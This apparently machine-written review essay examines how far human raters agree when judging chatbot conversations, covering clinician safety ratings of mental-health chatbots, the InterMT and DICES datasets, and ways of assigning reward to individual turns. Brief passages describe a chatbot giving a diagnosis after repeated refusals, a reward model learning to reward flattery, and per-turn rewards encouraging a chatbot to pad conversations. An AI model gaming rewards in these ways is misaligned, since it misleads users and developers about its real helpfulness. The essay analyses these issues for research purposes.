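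A developer can still reasonably use a rule that some experts reject. It has to decide whether its chatbot should remind users that it is an AI, and a written rule is easier to examine and challenge than an average of conflicting opinions. If expert A rates a reply 4 for boundaries and expert C rates it 2, the average is 3. On Jafari and colleagues' scale, a 3 means the reply has a partial disclaimer but is still slightly too directive, which may be neither expert's view.

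But high agreement under such a rule shows only that people can follow it. GPT-4o, given the same form, also agreed closely with the clinicians, reaching an alpha of 0.81 with their majority ratings. This suggests that much of the agreement comes from the form's instructions, although GPT-4o may also have learned clinical norms from its training data.

### Clinicians who cited the turns

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026), a test of chatbots' conversations with simulated teenagers, found that clinicians can still disagree with each other when they use a detailed rubric. Ten clinicians reviewed 30 conversations, and each conversation received three independent reviews. For each of 22 safety criteria, the reviewers decided whether it applied and, if so, whether the chatbot had met, partly met or missed it. Clinicians had refined the criteria over 11 rounds of review, discussion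 and scoring, but agreement among the three reviewers, measured by alpha, was only 0.55.

All three clinicians gave different answers for 46 of the 658 combinations of conversation and criterion (7%). In the VERA-MH study, which also had four possible answers, this happened in only one of 450 judgements.

The SAFE-Teen clinicians came from more varied backgrounds, including schools, hospitals and private practices. Their lower agreement fits the idea that working for one company helped the VERA-MH clinicians agree. However, SAFE-Teen's ratings came from sessions meant to calibrate the scoring, and its "partly met" option required clinicians to separate partial failures from complete ones, which they found hard.

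Mock and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to differences in values, priorities and assumptions. In one good example, clinicians couldn't agree on how much a chatbot should ask about risks when asking might introduce worries the teenager hadn't raised. But they support the general explanation by citing Jafari and colleagues rather than testing it on their own ratings.

Mock and colleagues may have the data to begin such a test, because each clinician recorded which turns were relevant to each criterion before seeing an AI judge's score. They don't report how often clinicians cited the same turns, but comparing the citations could help distinguish oversights from differences in judgement.

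In one of the simulated conversations, a 16-year-old with nightmares about past abuse asks whether they have post-traumatic stress disorder. The chatbot declines several times to diagnose them, but the teenager keeps asking, and it eventually says they probably have the disorder or something very close to it. SAFE-Teen's AI judge had instructions to give the worst score when a criterion applied more than once, so the chatbot failed despite its earlier refusals.

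Suppose two clinicians disagree about this conversation. If one cites only the early refusals and the other cites the later reply, the first may have missed that reply. If both cite it but give different scores, they probably disagree about whether "likely" amounts to a diagnosis or how serious it is to say so. Citations wouldn't settle every case, since a clinician might have read the later reply and not thought it worth citing.

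### Tests that could separate error from principle

Further ratings could distinguish the two explanations more clearly:

| Test | If mistakes cause the disagreement | If principles cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians rate the same conversations again weeks later | They often contradict their own ratings | They mostly repeat their ratings |
| Clinicians see the turns that a colleague cited | Many change their rating | Most keep their rating |
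| Clinicians state their principles before they start | The principles don't predict who will disagree | The principles predict who will disagree, and about what |

The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study rated each reply only once, so it is unclear how often they would have disagreed with themselves. Repeat ratings wouldn't be enough, though, because a clinician who had misunderstood a scale could make the same mistake both times. Showing clinicians a colleague's evidence and the exact wording of the item would help catch these errors. The colleague should be anonymous so that junior clinicians don't defer to senior ones.

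The third test needs more than three people. In Jafari and colleagues' study, each of the three psychiatrists had a different set of principles, so the effect of the principles can't be separated from each psychiatrist's habits. The psychiatrists also explained their principles after rating the replies, so they may have been justifying their scores. With several clinicians of each type, researchers could check whether those who share a principle agree more with one another than with everyone else.

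If clinicians answered every item, including those after the first fault, and then gave their own overall verdict, researchers could more easily separate the effect of VERA-MH's questions from the effect of its aggregation rule. They could calculate ratings from the same answers using the worst fault, the number of faults or an average. If clinicians agreed on the items but not on their own verdicts, the aggregation rule would account for much of the 0.77. Bentley and colleagues are considering having raters answer every item in future versions, though mainly to give developers more detail about what went wrong.

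Researchers could also test how much agreement depends on a choice of values by writing two versions of the form that differ on one disputed point, such as whether a missing AI reminder counts as a fault. If clinicians agreed with each other equally well using either version, researchers couldn't tell from that agreement which rule was better for users. A more relevant test would be to randomly assign users who aren't in crisis to chatbots with or without the reminder, then compare how often they seek help from other people.

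## InterMT and other preference data: what a conversation label tells a model

To improve a chatbot with people's ratings, a developer has to work out which of its replies to encourage. This is straightforward when people rate single replies. A rating of a whole conversation covers good and bad replies together, which makes the task harder, and disagreement between raters makes it harder still.

### Training on replies and on conversations

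Reward models usually learn from comparisons. The developer gives the model an item people preferred and one they rejected, and adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ is its score for the preferred item and r₂ its score for the rejected one. The expression inside the logarithm is the Bradley–Terry probability that the preferred item wins. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.31 if the preferred item leads by a point and 1.31 if it trails by a point.

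Two single replies being compared follow the same conversation history, so any difference in their scores has to come from the replies themselves, whereas two whole conversations may share only the opening question.

### One preference, four explanations

Suppose a rater prefers conversation A to conversation B. Each has four turns, and the reward model scores a conversation by averaging its turn scores. All of these sets of scores fit the rater's preference:

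| What happened | Turn scores, A | Turn scores, B |
|---|---|---|
| A was slightly better throughout | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| B made one serious mistake | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 1, 5 |
| A started badly and recovered | 2, 3, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 2, 1 |
| A started well and declined | 5, 5, 3, 2 | 2, 1, 4, 4 |

A's average is one point higher in every row, so the loss is always 0.31 and the label gives no reason to choose one row over another. But the rows have different implications for training, because A's first reply is worse than B's in the third row and better in the fourth. Training on this comparison alone would raise the scores of all four of A's replies equally, including any that deserved a 2.

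With more data, the reward model can learn that replies like A's first one are bad if they keep appearing in conversations that people reject. More data doesn't help when good and bad replies usually occur together. If a chatbot always flatters the user before giving good advice, the reward model may learn to score the flattery highly.

Disagreement adds to the ambiguity. Suppose three people compare A and B, and two choose A. The score gap that best fits their votes is ln 2, or about 0.69, which makes A look slightly better. But the third person may agree with the others about every turn and just weight the turns differently. If the fourth row is correct, weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 would give A a score of 2.9 and B a score of 3.5, so that person would vote for B. Or the third person may have liked A's replies less, or misread one. When the vote is split on a single reply, the developer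 at least knows which reply people disagree about.

### InterMT's turn and conversation ratings

*INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of both turns and whole conversations. Its dataset, InterMT, has 52,600 conversations that mix text and images. For example, a user might ask for a picture of a vase and then ask the assistant to move the vase. AI models wrote both sides of the conversations, starting from 15,604 opening questions.

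Thirty full-time crowdworkers rated the material in a fixed order. They scored each turn from 0 to 3 on four qualities and chose the better of two turns. They then scored the complete conversation on five qualities and chose the better of two conversations. These are the agreement rates:

| Single turns | Agreement | Whole conversations | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text matches images | 82.8% | Text matches images | 80.6% |
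| Coherent with earlier turns | 85.9% | Aware of context | 82.1% |
| Image quality | 84.1% | Consistent style | 83.2% |
| Text quality | 86.3% | Helpful and complete | 81.4% |
| | | Gets the crucial steps right | 83.7% |

Average agreement is 84.8% for turns and 82.2% for conversations. In the first two rows, which compare similar questions, agreement is also lower for conversations. But the gap is small, given that each figure has a reported spread of 2 to 3.5 points either way.

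It might even reverse after correcting for chance. When Chen and colleagues tested AI judges on InterMT, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the same text-quality score as people about 83% of the time, but its scores correlated with theirs at only 0.17. This suggests about 83% of the human scores were the same number. If so, two people would match about 70% of the time by chance, and 86.3% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.5. For consistent style, GPT-4o matched people 68% of the time with a correlation of 0.07, and a similar calculation gives a kappa of 0.6 to 0.7 between people. These are rough estimates, and some agreement about style was automatic because workers had to give a 3 when only one turn contained an image.

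### How the turn scores could affect the conversation scores

According to the paper, workers scored the conversations "based on the individual round annotations". This may have raised agreement on the conversation scores, since workers had already read each turn closely and could refer to their own turn scores.

The workers probably didn't just average their turn scores, though. If two workers differ by one point on one turn out of five, their averages are only 0.2 apart and will usually round to the same number. Averaging should therefore have produced at least as much agreement about conversations as about turns. Some of the conversation questions also covered things the turn scores didn't measure. Chen and colleagues found that replies could score well individually while the conversation drifted in style or missed key steps.

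Measuring the effect of the first step would require a second group of workers who score the conversations without scoring the turns. The agreement rates are also harder to interpret because reviewers sent labels with low consistency back to be redone, and the paper doesn't specify whether the rates come from before or after this.

Having workers explain their scores seems to have increased agreement. With written reasons, criticisms and suggestions, agreement about crucial steps rose from 83.7% to 88.3%. It also rose for two of the qualities rated for each turn, to 87.2% for how well text matched images and 85.8% for image quality. The paper describes the improvement as 5 to 10 points, but these figures show gains of 1.7 to 4.6 points.

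Chen and colleagues also trained AI judges on both kinds of preference, with more success on preferences between turns than between conversations. However, judges trained on conversations predicted preferences between turns better than judges trained on turns predicted preferences between conversations. The researchers think this is because people's overall preferences are more stable. We would also expect this result if workers based their conversation verdicts partly on their turn scores, because the conversation labels would then contain information about the turns.

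### Dividing one rating among the turns

If a developer has only one rating per conversation, a model can try to divide it among the turns. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) does this with a language model:

1. The researchers took recorded video conversations between pairs of people, which averaged 31 minutes and 159 turns. Afterwards, each person rated how positive or negative they had felt.
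2. They gave OpenAI's o3-mini one listener's rating and the transcript, and told it to divide the rating among the other speaker's remarks. Each remark could get a positive, negative or zero score, but the scores had to add up to the rating. In a second version, o3-mini also received written descriptions of the listener's voice, gaze and facial expressions.
3. They trained a small reward model to predict these scores from the text alone.
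4. They used the reward model to train Llama 2, a language model from 2023.
5. Crowdworkers compared replies from the resulting models and chose which model they would most like to talk to again.

The table compares both versions with two older methods. The first learns turn scores by fitting the totals, and the second adds a hand-designed rule for using the listener's facial expressions. The last column shows how much higher the predicted score was when the listener looked positive than when they didn't.

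| Source of the turn scores | Chosen to talk to again | Squared error in the total | Extra score when the listener looked positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 2 without this training) | 16.3% | | |
| Fitting the totals | 2.3% | 172 to 188 | 0.007 to 0.008 |
| Fitting the totals, plus facial expressions | 23.3% | 177 | 0.063 |
| o3-mini, text only | 20.0% | 25.0 | −0.001 |
| o3-mini, text and listener's reactions | 21.3% | 24.3 | 0.012 |

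The text-only version predicted the totals almost as well as the version with the listener's reactions, but its turn scores didn't track those reactions at all. As in the four-turn example, many ways of dividing a rating among the turns add up to the right total, so the totals can't be used to check the turn scores. Facial expressions provide an imperfect check, because people also smile out of politeness.

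A bad division can also do harm. People were much less likely to choose Llama 2 after it was trained on scores from the first older method. The hand-designed method did at least as well as o3-mini on this measure, despite fitting the totals much less closely. The paper presents o3-mini's main advantage as not having to design such rules by hand, which seems fair.

These results come from one training run per method, so small differences between models may not repeat. On a separate set of short, AI-written conversations, people chose the text-only version 3.7% of the time and the untrained model 5.3%. Crowdworkers judged single replies to an existing conversation, so the study doesn't show whether the method improves whole conversations, which is what the original ratings measured.

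### Giving credit as the conversation develops

*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) points out that rewards given after each turn can add up to the same total as a single reward given at the end. However, per-turn rewards also give the training algorithm information about how much of that total came from each turn.

One way to spread out a final reward is to track how promising the conversation looks. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) gives each turn

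credit = reward paid at that turn + Φ(after) − Φ(before)

where Φ, called the potential, estimates how well things are going and is set to zero at the start and the end. Suppose a four-turn conversation earns a final reward of 1, and the potential after the first three turns is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8. The turns then earn 0.5, −0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 1. The second turn loses credit because it made success less likely.

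People's running ratings could in principle supply the potential, but annotators of Alexa sessions hardly agreed on them, and someone who noticed a problem one turn late would penalise the wrong reply. The paper's method avoids another source of disagreement by using verifiable outcomes instead of people's verdicts on the conversation.

Other methods get turn rewards from different sources. *EIBench* (2026), which covers conversations about managing emotions, bases each reply's reward on changes in a simulated user's emotions and relationship with the chatbot. This needs no extra judge, but the rewards are only as good as the simulated user's imitation of a real one. For sales conversations, *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026) combines a reward for the whole session with rules about repetition, length and style at each turn. In emotional-support conversations, *MICA*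 (2026) credits a turn with its immediate reward and the rewards that follow, so a question that seems unhelpful at first can earn credit if it leads to good support later.

### DICES and disagreement about the last reply

Some data that looks like conversation ratings is about single replies. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The questions asked whether "the conversation" contained problems such as harmful content or bias, but raters were judging the chatbot's last reply, which was highlighted on their screens, with the earlier turns as context. Only the question about whether the text was legible covered the whole conversation.

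DICES is unusual for how many people rated each reply. In one part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States rated the same 350 replies on 16 safety questions. The researchers removed 19 raters for careless work, leaving 104 ratings per reply. About 60% of these ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

Which racial or ethnic group agreed most internally depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed most on a measure of inter-rater reliability. White raters agreed most, and multiracial raters least, on the share of a group that chose its most popular answer. If the reliability measure corrects for chance, this could be another case of the kappa paradox, with some groups calling nearly everything safe. These comparisons also don't show how much the groups disagreed with each other, since two groups could each be unanimous and reach opposite verdicts.

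The majority verdict differed from a safety expert's label on 34% of the replies. On 30%, the expert chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe", while the reverse happened on 4%. The experts wrote the rating guidelines, so they may have applied a stricter standard or noticed problems that other people missed. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to separate sincere disagreement from careless errors and badly designed questions. If a rater answered "yes" to any safety question, the reply counted as unsafe, so misunderstanding one question could change the rater's verdict.

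### Agreement on first and second turns

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early test of AI judges, has data on whether people agree less as a conversation continues. In the study, 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to 80 two-turn questions.

| | First turn | Second turn | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, counting ties | 63% | 67% | 33% |
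| Agreement, without ties | 81% | 82% | 50% |

Agreement didn't fall on the second turn. The four-point rise could be due to chance, since each figure that counts ties comes from about 700 comparisons.

The second turn may also have been easier to judge because the models differed more. People preferred proprietary models such as Claude and GPT-3.5 more often on the second turn than on the first, and clear differences make agreement easier. When GPT-4 acted as a judge, it agreed with people about 70% of the time on closely matched models and nearly 100% of the time on the most unequal ones. The larger differences on the second turn could have hidden any extra difficulty from the longer context. Two turns are also too few to say much about long conversations, and the table covers judgements of each turn, not of the two together.

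Annotators can also disagree about single turns. In UPHELD, the dataset from *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, annotators saw a professional writer's next message and an alternative, usually from an AI model, without knowing which was which. They rated how similar the two were in content and style, then decided whether the alternative was a reasonable way to continue. All five annotators agreed on only about 25% of items, and the average kappa was 0.33.

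Two of the three labels therefore measure how similar a reply is to one possible reply, rather than how good it is. A good reply that takes the conversation in a different direction could get a low score, and people may disagree about how low. On the third label, annotators found more than 80% of every AI model's replies reasonable, and this imbalance can lower kappa.

A developer could train only on the unanimous items, but this would discard three-quarters of the data and favour easy cases. Annotators agreed most about control items that were random messages or paraphrases of the writer's own message.

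### Choosing labels for training

Judging by the timings from the Emory study, rating every turn doesn't have to cost much more than rating the whole conversation. InterMT's workers earned about $9.40 an hour on average. At that rate, giving a whole conversation eight scores would cost 44 cents, while scoring every reply on one quality would cost about 39 cents and produce around 15 labels. Participants' own ratings can cost even less, since they can answer one question at the end and nobody has to read a transcript.

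AI judges could reduce the cost further, but *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on multi-turn conversations, cites evidence that their reliability can change over the rounds of an adversarial conversation. The judges tested on InterMT also matched people's scores poorly, with best average correlations of 0.24 for turns and 0.19 for conversations. Those models are now more than a year old, however.

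Per-turn ratings also give a model more information to learn from. A choice between two conversations carries at most one bit of information. Fifteen scores on a five-point scale could carry up to about 35 bits, though the real amount is much lower because scores within a conversation are related and raters make mistakes.

Disagreement reduces the information in each vote. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and raters make independent mistakes. If two raters agree 82% of the time, each is right about 90% of the time, and one vote carries about 0.53 bits of information. If agreement falls to 68%, each is right about 80% of the time, and a vote carries 0.28 bits. The developer would need nearly twice as many votes to get the same information.

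Conversation labels are useful mainly because they can reflect effects across turns, which per-turn rewards can miss. Per-turn rewards can also encourage the wrong behaviour. If training adds up the turn scores, a chatbot that asks four polite but unnecessary questions, each worth 4, gets 16 points before it has helped at all, while one that solves the problem immediately gets 5. Averaging the scores removes the incentive to prolong the conversation, but the chatbot that asked the questions would still average 3.4 even if its final answer scored only 1. A label for the whole conversation can penalise the delay directly.

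Both kinds of label lose information when a developer combines several people's votes into one. Suppose 40% of people would call a reply unsafe. A majority vote among all of them would label it safe, but a majority of three randomly chosen raters would label it unsafe 35% of the time. The final label doesn't show how large the minority was or how much the result depended on which raters were chosen.

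Averaging conversation ratings can also hide differences in how people weight the turns. In the constructed example of a declining conversation, the verdicts of the raters who favoured early or late turns average 3.35, close to the 3.4 from a rater who weights every turn equally. A developer who kept only the average could not tell that the raters disagreed. Keeping the individual votes would at least show the disagreement.
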